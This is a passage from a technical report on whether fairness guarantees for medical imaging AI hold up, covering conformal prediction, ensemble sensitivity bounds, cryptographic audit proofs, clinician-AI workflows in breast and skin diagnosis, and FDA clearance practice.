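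Verification software does the same for every layer of a network. The calculated ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so the software may fail to prove something that is true. Exact methods avoid this but become very slow for large networks.

The bigger difficulty for imaging is deciding which patients are similar. A verifier can change "male" to "female" on a loan form and keep everything else the same, but an X-ray has no such field to change, even though networks can recognise race from the image.

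Pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity between medical images. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, brightening every pixel by 0.01 gives a Euclidean distance of $224\times0.01=2.24$. Adding a faint nodule that changes a 10-by-10 patch by 0.1 gives a distance of only 1. A definition loose enough to count the brightened image as similar would also count the one with the nodule, so a model would have to ignore the nodule to satisfy it.

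*Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) used a generative model to define which photographs of faces count as similar. For X-rays, such a certificate would depend on the generator changing only the intended attribute, as the test by Ma and colleagues does. Even with a perfect definition of similarity, the certificate would not guarantee sensitivity, because a model that calls every patient healthy treats similar patients identically.

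### Training methods that can refuse to return a model

Some methods build the guarantee into training. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019) introduced Seldonian algorithms in *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines*. The user chooses a fairness condition and the largest acceptable probability of violating it, for example a sensitivity gap of at most 5 points and a 5% probability. The algorithm trains a candidate model on one part of the data and tests the condition on the rest. If the test can't establish the condition with enough confidence, the algorithm returns "no solution found" instead of a model.

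As with Huang and Hooker's three verdicts, a model does not pass just because there is too little data. Thomas and colleagues demonstrated the approach on students' grades and simulated insulin dosing, not on images. The guarantee applies to patients from the same population as the test data, and it needs about as many patients as any other test of the same condition. Developers also can't keep testing models until one passes. If five unfair models each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 23%.

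FARE, a method by Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2023), limits how unfair models that other people might train later can be. It sorts people into a limited number of cells and gives later models only each person's cell. Suppose group A has 50%, 30% and 20% of its members in three cells, and group B has 45%, 30% and 25%. A model that flags only the third cell would flag 5 percentage points more of group B, and no other rule based on the cells could produce a larger gap. FARE estimates these shares from data and calculates an upper limit on the gap that holds with high probability.

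The certificate in this example concerns demographic parity, which fits diagnosis badly. Counting only ill patients in each cell would give a certified limit on the gap in sensitivity instead, but would require many more patients. FARE's demonstrations used tables of data about people. Its cells come from a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no splits, and sorting X-rays into a few cells this way would discard much of the detail needed for diagnosis.

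### Equal coverage from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives the doctor a set of possible diagnoses instead of one. It guarantees that the set contains the right diagnosis for at least a chosen share of patients, such as 90%. The share of patients whose set contains the right diagnosis is called coverage, and equalised coverage means reaching the chosen share in every group.

The method works with any model that gives each diagnosis a probability. For each patient in a calibration set with known diagnoses, the developer calculates a mismatch, which is 1 minus the model's probability for the true diagnosis. The developer then sorts the $n$ patients' mismatches from smallest to largest. For a target of 90%, the limit is the mismatch in position $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up. For a new patient, the set contains every diagnosis whose mismatch is at or below the limit.

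Suppose a developer calibrates a skin model separately on 19 patients from each of two groups. Each group's limit is its 18th smallest mismatch, which is 0.60 for group A and 0.80 for group B. A new photograph then gives these results.

| Diagnosis | Probability | Mismatch | In the set for group A? | In the set for group B? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless mole | 60% | 0.40 | Yes | Yes |
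| Melanoma | 25% | 0.75 | No | Yes |
| Other | 15% | 0.85 | No | No |

The same model output gives one diagnosis for a patient in group A and two for a patient in group B. Coverage is at least 90% in both groups, but the doctor gets a less definite answer for the patient in group B.

Without separate calibration for each group, the coverage guarantee holds only on average across all patients. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) gives an example with 95% White and 5% Black patients. Coverage could be 92% for White patients and 62% for Black patients and still meet an overall target of 90%.

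Calibrating each group separately fixes this for groups that do not overlap. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) notes that the guarantee then holds exactly, even for small samples. Later methods, including *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025), extend coverage guarantees to a finite list of overlapping groups, such as women and patients over 80.

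The 90% guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as patients, so the true coverage for a small group can be well below 90%. With 19 calibration patients, about one calibration in 20 leaves the true coverage at 77% or lower. With fewer than nine, the limit doesn't exist, so the set has to contain every diagnosis. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) also points out that dividing the calibration data makes coverage in each group more variable.

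No method can guarantee coverage for every conceivable group without making assumptions or producing prediction sets too large to be useful. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (Zhong, Tai and colleagues, 2026) explains that this rules out a useful guarantee for each individual patient. The calibration set may contain nobody quite like the next patient, so it provides no evidence about that patient's diagnosis without an assumption about how patients resemble each other. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) calls equalised coverage for groups named in advance a pragmatic compromise.

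Improving coverage for the worst-served groups often requires larger prediction sets. Zhong and colleagues found this with several existing methods on MIMIC-IV, a dataset of hospital records. Their own method estimates how large a mismatch to expect for each patient, using data from patients with similar mismatches. If those estimates were perfect, coverage would be equal in every group. For the estimates the method actually produces, they prove only the overall coverage, though they observed smaller gaps between groups in experiments. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025) similarly predicts ranges for changes in brain volume instead of a diagnosis, and poorly covered groups reached the target because their ranges became wider.

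Many imaging models only detect whether a disease is present, so the possible sets are "ill", "healthy" and "ill or healthy". Mehrtens and colleagues describe two ways to reach 90% coverage. In one, 80% of patients get a correct single answer, 10% get a wrong one and 10% get both options. In the other, 90% get both options and 10% get a wrong answer. If the first pattern occurred in group A and the second in group B, coverage would be equal, but nobody in group B would get a correct single answer.

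Conformal guarantees also fail when the patient population changes. Mehrtens and colleagues tested them on skin images with seven diagnoses and on microscope images of tissue that might contain tumour. Coverage met the target on patients like those in the calibration set, but fell short on tissue from two other clinics and when the researchers changed how common tumours were. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored it. In the skin data, coverage was above the target for moles and below it for melanoma, even though overall coverage met the target.

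Calibrating separately for ill and healthy patients helps when prevalence changes. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) compared separate calibration with a single overall calibration for 11 language models that accept or reject items in a clinical checking task. The target was at most 5% disagreement among the certified decisions. As the share of items that should be rejected varied from 5% to 50%, the worst model had between 5.7% and 9.5% disagreement under the single calibration. With separate calibration for each class, the worst figure was 3.9%. This protection lasts only while the cases within each class stay similar.

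The most useful version for imaging would calibrate separately on the ill patients in each group, so that the prediction set includes "ill" for at least 90% of them. This is close to a minimum sensitivity, although a set containing both "ill" and "healthy" would also count as a success. *Beyond Procedure* also cites randomised trials in which equalising coverage led to unequal outcomes when people used the sets to make decisions.

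### Guarantees tested on medical images

*OxEnsemble* (Rystrøm, Fu and Russell, 2025) offers a guarantee of minimum sensitivity in every group, which is closer to what a clinician might want. Its 21 small classifiers share one image network and decide by majority vote. The developer tunes each classifier on held-out patients so that it reaches the minimum in each group.

Their theorem states that if every classifier meets the minimum in a group, the majority vote does too, provided the ensemble is "competent" for ill patients in that group. Roughly, this means a large majority of the classifiers is more likely to be right than wrong. They prove that the ensemble is competent if every classifier's sensitivity is above 50% and the classifiers make independent errors. With independent errors and 70% sensitivity each, a majority vote of 21 classifiers would catch 97% of ill patients.

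The independence assumption is doubtful, because many of the classifiers are likely to miss the same faint lesion, especially when they share a network. Without independence, the majority vote can catch fewer ill patients than each classifier does alone. Suppose a group has ten ill patients and the ensemble has three classifiers. All three catch the same four patients, and each of the other six is caught by only one classifier, two patients per classifier. Each classifier then catches six of the ten, but the majority vote catches only four. Rystrøm and colleagues measured competence directly and found that violations largely disappeared above a sensitivity of 50%. This is encouraging, but it is evidence about their datasets rather than a proof.

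A classifier may also do better on the tuning patients than on new ones. To be confident that sensitivity in the test data exceeds 50%, the developer needs a sensitivity in the tuning data of at least

$$0.5+\tfrac12 z\sqrt{\tfrac1m+\tfrac1n},$$

where $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of ill patients from the smallest group in the tuning and test data, and $z$ is 1.645 for 95% confidence. The last column applies this formula to the three datasets, assuming that ill patients are spread evenly across the splits.

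| Dataset | Task | Groups | Ill patients in smallest group | Sensitivity needed in tuning data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HAM10000 | Skin cancer | Age | 94 | 77% |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Skin conditions | Skin type | 60 | 78% |
| Harvard-FairVLMed | Glaucoma | Race | 399 | 68% |

Rystrøm and colleagues planned the splits for a figure of 70%, which gives a confidence of just under 90% in the two skin datasets. They also advise having about 20 ill patients from each group in both the tuning and test data, but the Fitzpatrick17k test set would have only about 15 from the smallest group.

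A minimum of 50% is far too low for cancer screening. For a minimum of 80%, the general version of the formula would require a sensitivity of 102% in the Fitzpatrick17k tuning data, which is impossible. Lowering that required sensitivity to 85% would take about 346 ill patients from the smallest group in each of the two sets.

OxEnsemble performed well as a training method. Its best accuracy at each minimum sensitivity from 50% to 100% averaged 68% on Fitzpatrick17k, compared with about 51% for ordinary training, and 71% on HAM10000, compared with 66%. The theory gives much weaker limits on the gap between groups, because voting can help one group more than another. In one comparison on Fitzpatrick17k, OxEnsemble's fairness violation was 0.057, slightly worse than the 0.048 of a single-model method.

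Luo, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness Guarantees in Equitable Deep Learning*, try to predict how badly a model could serve a group from how unusual the group's data are. Their bound is

$$\text{group's loss}\le\text{overall loss}+B\,\lVert\mu_i-\mu\rVert+B\sqrt{\lVert\Sigma_i-\Sigma\rVert},$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss, $\mu_i$ and $\Sigma_i$ are the mean and covariance (a measure of spread) of the group's data, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are those of the whole population.

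They compared the theory with results on eye images, chest X-rays, skin images and photographs of faces. For one model that detects age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease, the bound on the loss for Black patients is the overall loss plus $0.53B+0.19B$, where $B$ is the maximum possible loss. The bound therefore allows their loss to exceed the average by 72% of the maximum. For Black patients in the chest X-ray results, the same calculation adds $1.87B$ to the overall loss. This is more than the maximum, so the bound rules out no possible loss.

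The proof also wrongly assumes that images and diagnoses together follow a normal distribution, which is impossible for a diagnosis that is either present or absent. It then treats the maximum loss as a limit on how fast the loss can change, but an error score of 0 or 1 never exceeds 1 and still jumps from one to the other at the threshold. Luo and colleagues report that groups with more unusual features tended to have lower AUROCs. This could help auditors decide which groups to examine, but it doesn't guarantee fairness.

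### Proofs that the test took place

A developer can use cryptography to prove that a particular model passed a test without revealing the model. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the model's internal numbers. Finding another model with the same code is practically impossible. The developer then runs the test and produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check that the committed model produced the reported results without seeing its numbers or the patients' images. A hospital could later ask for proof that the same model produced a prediction for an individual patient.

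Segal, Adi and colleagues (2021) developed a system of this type in *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data*. It lets a tester with private data examine a company's private model, and it also covers tests on public data. Keeping the test data private helps because a developer who knows the test cases can train a model to pass them. The drawback is that producing a proof usually takes far more computing than running the model.

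These proofs prevent a company from submitting one model for testing and selling another. But they certify only the calculation, not the data behind it. In the earlier example of biased diagnoses, a cryptographic proof would correctly confirm the measured sensitivity of 80%, even though the true figure was 56%.

None of the certificates described here covers a product in clinical use. The guarantees for medical images are based on public research datasets. Newer work on fairer imaging models, such as the synthetic X-rays of Jia and colleagues, has measured reductions in fairness gaps but has not proven limits on them. The table compares the main approaches against the nine parts of a complete guarantee.

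| Part | Shift bounds | Individual fairness verification | Seldonian methods and FARE | Conformal prediction | OxEnsemble | Cryptographic proofs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model version | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed; FARE fixes only the cells | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed and provable |
| Clinical use | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Threshold | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed; any in FARE | Sets the size of the diagnosis set | Fixed by tuning | Fixed |
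| Criterion | Average loss or growth of a gap | Similar results for similar inputs | User's choice; mainly demographic parity in FARE | Coverage | Minimum sensitivity | Whatever the test measured |
| Groups | Named in advance | None needed | Named in advance | Named in advance | Named in advance | Those in the test |
| Margin | Calculated | Tolerance for similar inputs | User's choice; calculated in FARE | Target coverage, with no limit on set size | Minimum level, not a gap | That of the test |
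| Population | Any within an assumed distance | Any input in the verified range | Same as the test data | Same as the calibration data | Same as the tuning data | Test cases only |
| Confidence | Certain if the inputs are exact | Certain | Stated probability | Average over calibration sets | Stated probability if errors are independent | Near certainty about the calculation |
| Period of validity | None | None | None | None | None | None |

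## Does a fair model lead to fair care?

The proofs in the previous section don't cover what happens before the scan or after the model's output. Before a patient with cancer gets treatment, someone has to offer the scan, a clinician has to act on the model's output, and the patient has to come back for more tests. Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 people with a disease, and a model has a sensitivity of 80% in both. For simplicity, suppose also that clinicians recall only the patients the model flags.

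| Step | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Have the disease | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Have a scan | 750 (75%) | 600 (60%) |
| Get a positive call from the model | 600 (80%) | 480 (80%) |
| Get a recall from the clinician | 570 (95%) | 408 (85%) |
| Complete the tests and start treatment | 513 (90%) | 306 (75%) |

The model detects disease equally well in both groups, but 51% of ill people in group A get treatment, compared with 31% in group B.

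Care can also be equal across groups when the model's performance is not. Suppose the model catches 80% of cancers in group A and 70% in group B. A radiologist also reads every scan, and the hospital recalls a woman if either flags her scan. If the radiologist catches half of the cancers that the model misses in group A and two thirds of those it misses in group B, the hospital finds 90% of cancers in both groups.

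### Who gets a scan, and whose scan the model reads

Unequal access to scans is hard to judge without knowing who would have benefited. *Racial Differences in Screening Eligibility by Breast Density After State-Level Insurance Expansion* used 68,478 mammograms from one hospital to examine which women in Pennsylvania qualified for insurance cover for extra screening. Ordinary screening found cancer at similar rates in Black and White women (5.6 and 5.9 per 1,000). Interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds after a clear mammogram, were less common in Black women (0.4 per 1,000, compared with 1.2). Taken at face value, the counts imply that screening had a sensitivity of 93% for Black women and 84% for White women. White women may therefore have had more to gain from extra scans, or the records may have captured fewer of the interval cancers in Black women.

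A model that is fair on the images it reads can still benefit one group less than another if it doesn't read as many of that group's images. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial product called Mia at a screening service in Aberdeen. A coding error kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching Mia, and another 1,260 examinations, about 10% of those that did reach it, fell outside its intended use. All these women still had the usual human readers, but they missed any benefit from Mia.

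### What clinicians do with the advice

The best evidence on this step comes from Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*. They ran an online experiment with doctors from 39 countries, including 389 dermatologists, 459 primary care physicians, and some trainees and other doctors. Participants saw photographs from a set of 364 covering 46 skin diseases, with roughly equal numbers for each skin type. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. If the model suggested a different diagnosis, they could ignore it, add it to their list or make it their leading diagnosis.

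The model identified the correct disease 47% of the time, with very similar accuracy across skin types. Groh and colleagues counted Fitzpatrick types 5 and 6 as dark skin and types 1 to 4 as light. Their main analysis covered the 296 dermatologists and 350 primary care physicians who passed an attention check and completed at least ten cases.

| | Dermatologists | Primary care physicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
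| Right disease among three diagnoses, without the model | 38% | 19% |
| Shortfall for dark skin on that measure | 3 points (not significant) | 4 points |
| Right leading diagnosis for the eight main diseases, without the model | 27% | 13% |
| Right leading diagnosis for the eight main diseases, with the model | 36% | 22% |
| Change in the gap between skin tones, leading diagnosis | About 1 point wider (not significant) | 5 points wider |

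A model that was equally accurate on light and dark skin widened the gap in primary care physicians' diagnostic accuracy between the two. Their accuracy rose on both, but by less on dark skin, so this was not levelling down. A certifier who set minimum accuracy levels would count the assistance as an improvement, while one who limited the gap might reject it.

Groh and colleagues suggest that the model prompts doctors to consider diseases they can't rule out, and that generalists know less about which diseases they can rule out in dark skin. This is plausible but untested. The contrast with dermatologists is less certain than the widening. For the leading diagnosis, the difference between the two groups could easily be chance (p = 0.23). It was significant (p = 0.03) only when the researchers counted an answer as right if the disease appeared anywhere in the final list.

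Putting the "update my top prediction" button last instead of first also lowered the accuracy of the leading diagnosis, by 12 points for dermatologists and 7 for primary care physicians. The researchers found no significant evidence that the button's position changed the gap between skin tones.

Unequal care can continue after the diagnosis. Dermatologists said they would biopsy dark skin less often than light skin for cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a potentially fatal cancer, but more often for eczema and pityriasis rosea, which are common and not life-threatening.

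The experiment had no real patients, and a single photograph gives a doctor much less information than a visit. Participants also learned the right answer after each case, which rarely happens in a clinic. Even the evidence on unaided doctors is limited. For *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones*, Ding, Chin and colleagues (2026) searched 3,724 articles and included only 16 that compared doctors' or medical students' accuracy between skin tones.

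Clinicians can also shrink a model's gap by overruling it. In Aberdeen, Mia flagged 1,345 women whom the human readers had not recalled. Reviewers rechecked these cases and recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of healthy women in group A and 15% in group B, and reviewers dismiss 96% of those flags in both groups. Then 0.4% of healthy women in group A and 0.6% in group B are recalled unnecessarily. The gap falls from 5 percentage points to 0.2, although a healthy woman in group B is still 1.5 times as likely to be recalled.

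### Group results from breast screening trials

Trials in working clinics capture these human decisions, but they need very large numbers of participants to compare groups. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or AI-supported screening. The AI product determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them find suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, with the same specificity. The improvement was consistent across age and breast density.

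For women with extremely dense breasts, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), a trade publication. That was 9 points below the overall sensitivity with AI and 14 points below it without. The smaller gap with AI is encouraging, but the published rates imply only about 780 cancers in the whole trial, and few of them can have been in this group.

At a sensitivity of 80%, the sample-size formula from the fourth section requires about 1,100 cancers per group to show that two groups' sensitivities are within 5 points of each other. Showing that AI *helps* two groups equally requires more, because each group's sensitivity must be estimated both with and without AI. Comparing four estimates instead of two doubles the variance, so with the same margin and a power of 80%, each estimate needs about 2,200 cancers, for a total of 8,800.

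*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the German PRAIM study, which had 2,881 cancers among 461,818 women. The researchers compared examinations that radiologists read with and without AI support. The radiologists chose when to use AI, so the researchers adjusted for differences between the two sets of examinations. After adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it.

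| Women | Change in detection rate with AI | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 50–59 | +12% | −4% to +31% |
| Aged 60–69 | +23% | +6% to +42% |
| Dense breasts | +19% | −1% to +41% |
| Non-dense breasts | +17% | +2% to +33% |
| First screening | +19% | −5% to +49% |
| Later screening | +18% | +4% to +33% |

The data don't show that AI helped only older women, even though only the interval for older women excludes zero. Detection rose by a factor of 1.23 in older women and 1.12 in younger women. The ratio of those factors is 1.09, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.88 to 1.35, so the benefit could be larger in either age group.

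Evidence on race and ethnicity is weaker. MASAI did not include such data, according to an expert in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women*. PRAIM reports group results only for age, breast density and screening round. In the older NHS images that Kelly and colleagues analysed, the model's sensitivity for women of mixed ethnicity could have been between 0 and 16 percentage points lower than the first human reader's. For women from the most deprived areas, it could have been anywhere from 10 points lower to 24 points higher. Kelly and colleagues' live test included only 73 cancers, and the Aberdeen study included 117.

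These studies give good evidence that AI can improve breast screening on average, but none included enough cancer cases to show that it does so equally for different groups.

### After the recall

A clinic can make care more equal at the follow-up step without changing the model. HealthDay's *AI Risk Stratification Can ID High-Risk Women From Screening Mammograms* (2026) describes a study at an urban safety-net facility in the US, a type of provider that serves many patients with little or no insurance. A model called Mirai estimated each woman's risk of breast cancer within a year. The clinic offered the tenth of women at highest estimated risk an immediate reading of their mammogram and a same-day appointment for any further tests they needed.

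In the opening example, only 75% of recalled patients in group B completed their tests and started treatment. If same-day tests raised that to 90%, another 61 people would get treatment, more than if the model's sensitivity in group B rose from 80% to 95%. But patients are offered same-day tests based on their risk scores, so if the scores are too low for one group, fewer of its high-risk women will get a same-day appointment.

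### Dividing cases between the model and the clinician

Some proposals would have radiologists read only some of the scans, which makes the choice of scans a fairness question. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study in which only scans that a model rated high-risk would go to a radiologist. This could cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening now finds, but that average could hide a large gap between groups. If one group had 10% of the cancers now found and all of the missed ones, it would lose 27% of its detected cancers.

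*People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation* (Zhang, Masroor and colleagues, April 2026) proposes PecMan, a system that tries to divide cases between AI and clinicians with fairness in mind. PecMan has a separate classifier for each patient group, such as one for women and one for men. Another network, the gate, selects which classifiers to use for each image and whether to ask a clinician. A final network combines their answers. The developer needs to know patients' groups during training, but the hospital doesn't need to record them to use the system.

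The paper proves a limit on the difference in average error between groups. Let $L_j(x)$ be the expected error of reader $j$ on image $x$, where a reader is either a classifier or the clinician, and let $g_j(x)$ be the weight that the gate gives that reader. The proof assumes that the gate does almost as well as always choosing the best reader for the image:

$$\sum_j g_j(x)L_j(x)\le \min_j L_j(x)+\varepsilon(x).$$

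Here $\varepsilon(x)$ is the allocation error, the cost of sending the image to the wrong reader. The gap between groups $a$ and $b$ is then at most

$$\left|E\left[\min_j L_j(x)\mid a\right]-E\left[\min_j L_j(x)\mid b\right]\right|+\bar\varepsilon,$$

where $\bar\varepsilon$ is the larger of the two groups' average allocation errors.

For example, suppose always choosing the best reader would give an error rate of 8% in group A and 12% in group B, and imperfect allocation adds at most 3 percentage points in either group. Group A's error rate would be between 8% and 11%, and group B's between 12% and 15%. The largest possible gap is 15 − 8 = 7 points, which is the 4-point gap under perfect allocation plus the 3 points from allocation error.

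The bound is only as reliable as its figure for allocation error, which the paper assumes but does not measure. To measure it, an auditor would need to know how often each classifier and each clinician is wrong on each kind of image, which takes more data than an ordinary audit. The gate is also likely to make more mistakes on types of patients that were rare in its training data. If allocation error were 10 points, the bound in the example would be 14 points.

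The proof also leaves out the network that produces the final answer, and it requires the weights to add up to one, a condition the paper does not state for this result. Otherwise, the weighted total is not an average of the readers' errors. In the paper's examples, the weights add up to between 1.6 and 2.1, so the bound does not apply directly to the system's real error rate.

Zhang, Masroor and colleagues tested PecMan on skin images, mammograms and two chest X-ray datasets. They scored each method by its AUROC with a penalty for gaps between groups, averaged over different levels of human involvement. PecMan beat the best competing method by 1.1 to 1.6 points on each dataset. But the clinicians were simulated, and their errors were spread at random across the images. Real doctors tend to struggle with the same images as the model, and Groh and colleagues found that doctors' accuracy can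 vary with skin tone. PecMan's advantage could therefore be smaller in a clinic, as Zhang, Masroor and colleagues partly acknowledge.

Even a perfect gate could leave groups with different waiting times. In the live NHS test, the model typically finished its reading 18 minutes after the scan, while the first human reading came after about two days. If the model could clear patients by itself and the gate sent more of group B to clinicians, group B would wait longer for results.

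### What should the certificate cover?

The case for certifying the model alone is that its maker controls it. A maker can fix a sensitivity gap but can't train a hospital's doctors or make patients attend follow-up appointments. The model can also be tested on archived images, which is the only realistic way to collect enough cancer cases from small groups.

Workflows, by contrast, vary too much for one certificate to cover them all. Across the five NHS services in the study by Kelly and colleagues, the share of mammograms sent to arbitration, where further readers settle the decision, ranged from 2.7% to 12.1%. At four of the five, the second reader could see the first reader's opinion. The result of testing a workflow could also stop being valid when experienced staff leave.

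The argument for certifying the workflow is that patients experience the workflow's results, not the model's. Groh and colleagues argue for testing people and AI together in the intended setting, because the same model affected the skin-tone gap differently depending on who used it. The Aberdeen study shows that the workflow can change recalls even when the model and threshold are fixed. As an extra reader, Mia raised recalls by 11.3%. In a simulation where it also replaced the second human reader whenever it and the first reader agreed that a woman was healthy, recalls fell by between 2.9% and 5.6%.

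Makers control more than the model, which weakens the argument from control. They also design the display, recommend a threshold and specify who should use the product. It is reasonable to expect them to test all of this with the intended users and report the results for each patient group. Attendance, staffing and access to treatment are the hospital's responsibility, and the maker's tests cannot guarantee them. A certificate for the model alone is still useful, but it supports claims only about the model's errors, not about equal care.

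## What do regulators and certification bodies check today?

A company usually needs a regulator's clearance or a certification body's approval before it can sell an imaging model for clinical use. The main schemes in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom do not require the company to prove that the model's results for different patient groups differ by no more than a stated margin. Reviewers mostly read the company's own documents, including its test results. Some schemes instead inspect an organisation's processes, such as how a hospital chooses and monitors its AI products. Outside bodies rarely measure a product's performance in each patient group.

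### Clearance by comparison

The FDA had authorised 1,430 AI devices by December 2025, 76% of them in radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process, in which the maker has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the new device must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the maker has to show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate. The predicate does not have to use AI (FDA, 2025).

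*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers all 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. The FDA cleared 159 through 510(k) and authorised the other nine through De Novo review, which is for new types of device with no suitable predicate. The median review took 151 days for 510(k) and 372 for De Novo. The median predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years, and 50 of the 141 different predicates were not AI devices.

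Comparing a new product with a predicate device can protect patients from a product that is worse overall, but it is a weak check on fairness. If nobody measured the predicate's sensitivity in a particular group, the new product's sensitivity in that group can't be compared with it.

Small losses can also build up. Suppose a product has a sensitivity of 85% for everyone, and one group accounts for 10% of ill patients. Four successors follow, each using the one before as its predicate. With each successor, sensitivity falls by 3 percentage points in that group and stays the same for everyone else. Overall sensitivity falls by only 0.3 points each time, which a reviewer would probably accept. By the fourth successor, sensitivity is 83.8% overall but 73% in that group.

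### What the FDA asks about patient groups

A reviewer could catch such a decline by checking each group's results. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) announced draft guidance that recommends this, partly to collect evidence on whether a device benefits people of different races, ethnicities, sexes and ages "similarly". The draft gives no number for how similar the results should be.

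The FDA recommends that makers plan their group analyses before the test and break down results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, hospital and equipment. They should give every performance estimate a confidence interval and report group results at each threshold users can choose. The test patients should resemble the people who will use the product, and the agency suggests at least three geographically varied US sites. If a maker has no demographic data, it should explain why and how it has controlled the resulting risk.

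Other recommendations call for makers to account for repeated images of one patient, describe the uncertainty in the reference standard, and record which version of the model they tested. For products that help clinicians make decisions, the main evidence is typically a reader study, which compares clinicians' performance with and without the AI.

The FDA also warns about software that rejects poor images before the model reads them, because some of the rejected images may be difficult cases. It suggests recalculating the results as if the model had got every rejected case wrong. Suppose a model catches 90% of disease in the images it accepts from each of two groups, A and B, but rejects images from 5% of ill patients in group A and 20% in group B. If the rejected cases count as misses, sensitivity is 85.5% in group A and 72% in group B. A maker would find this difference only by running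 the check separately for each group.

The main weakness is the standard of proof for group results. For overall performance, the FDA generally expects the standard of proof recommended for fairness in the fourth section. The maker sets a goal in advance, and the whole confidence interval must meet it. For example, if the goal is a sensitivity of at least 80% and the model catches 255 of 300 cancers, the estimate is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of 80.5% to 88.6%. The model passes because the whole interval is above 80%.

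If 30 of those 300 cancers were in Black women and the model caught 24, its estimated sensitivity for them would be 80%, with an interval from 63% to 90%. The true figure could be well above or far below the goal. The FDA asks for a larger sample only if the maker makes a specific claim about the group. Otherwise, makers should try to include "reasonable numbers of patients for each subgroup" so that the results are meaningful.

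A company that wants to advertise equal sensitivity in Black women must test enough of them to support the claim, but a company that makes no such claim can test far fewer, even if hospitals will use the product on Black women. This gives makers a reason to avoid claims about specific groups. The FDA could narrow a product's intended use if it found seriously poor performance in a group, but it would first need enough evidence to recognise the problem.

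The draft covers six of the nine parts of a complete guarantee fairly thoroughly: the model version, clinical use, thresholds, groups, population and confidence intervals. It does not choose a fairness criterion, set a margin between groups, or give a date on which the evidence expires.

### Draft recommendations and binding rules

None of these recommendations is binding. The document is not yet final, and "should" in FDA guidance means that something is recommended but not required. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the B-list, which is for documents the agency intends to publish if resources permit. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that finalising it was one of the agency's top priorities in the next year's plan.

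The FDA has considered a numerical margin for at least one other kind of device. Pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger and estimate blood oxygen from light passing through the skin, can give less accurate readings on darker skin. A separate draft guidance from January 2025 proposed limits on how much their errors could differ between skin tones. That guidance is also unfinished, and Taylor lists it among the FDA's second-tier priorities.

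A pulse oximeter is easier to test than a cancer detector. Researchers can compare an oximeter's readings with blood samples from healthy volunteers and take many measurements from each person, whereas measuring a cancer detector's sensitivity requires patients who have cancer. The oximeter draft shows that a regulator can set a margin, but it doesn't solve the shortage of diseased patients for testing imaging AI.

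The FDA also makes limited demands after a product goes on sale. It acknowledges that tests before sale may not fully control the risks, because patients, diseases and equipment change. It says makers should monitor performance, but it generally does not require a monitoring plan in a 510(k) application. Makers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but a fairness gap could easily go undetected in these reports, because each missed cancer looks like an ordinary error until somebody compares miss rates across groups.

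The FDA may soon rely more on monitoring devices after they are sold. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes an August 2026 FDA discussion paper on whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. The discussion paper covers devices that use generative AI, whose outputs can vary. This trade would help with distribution shift only if the monitoring measured results by group. A Senate draft on the FDA's powers over AI followed in the autumn, but as a draft it gives the agency no new authority.

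US anti-discrimination law applies to hospitals rather than to device makers. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule explicitly extended this to tools that support clinical decisions, including AI. Since May 2025, hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use variables that measure those characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools.

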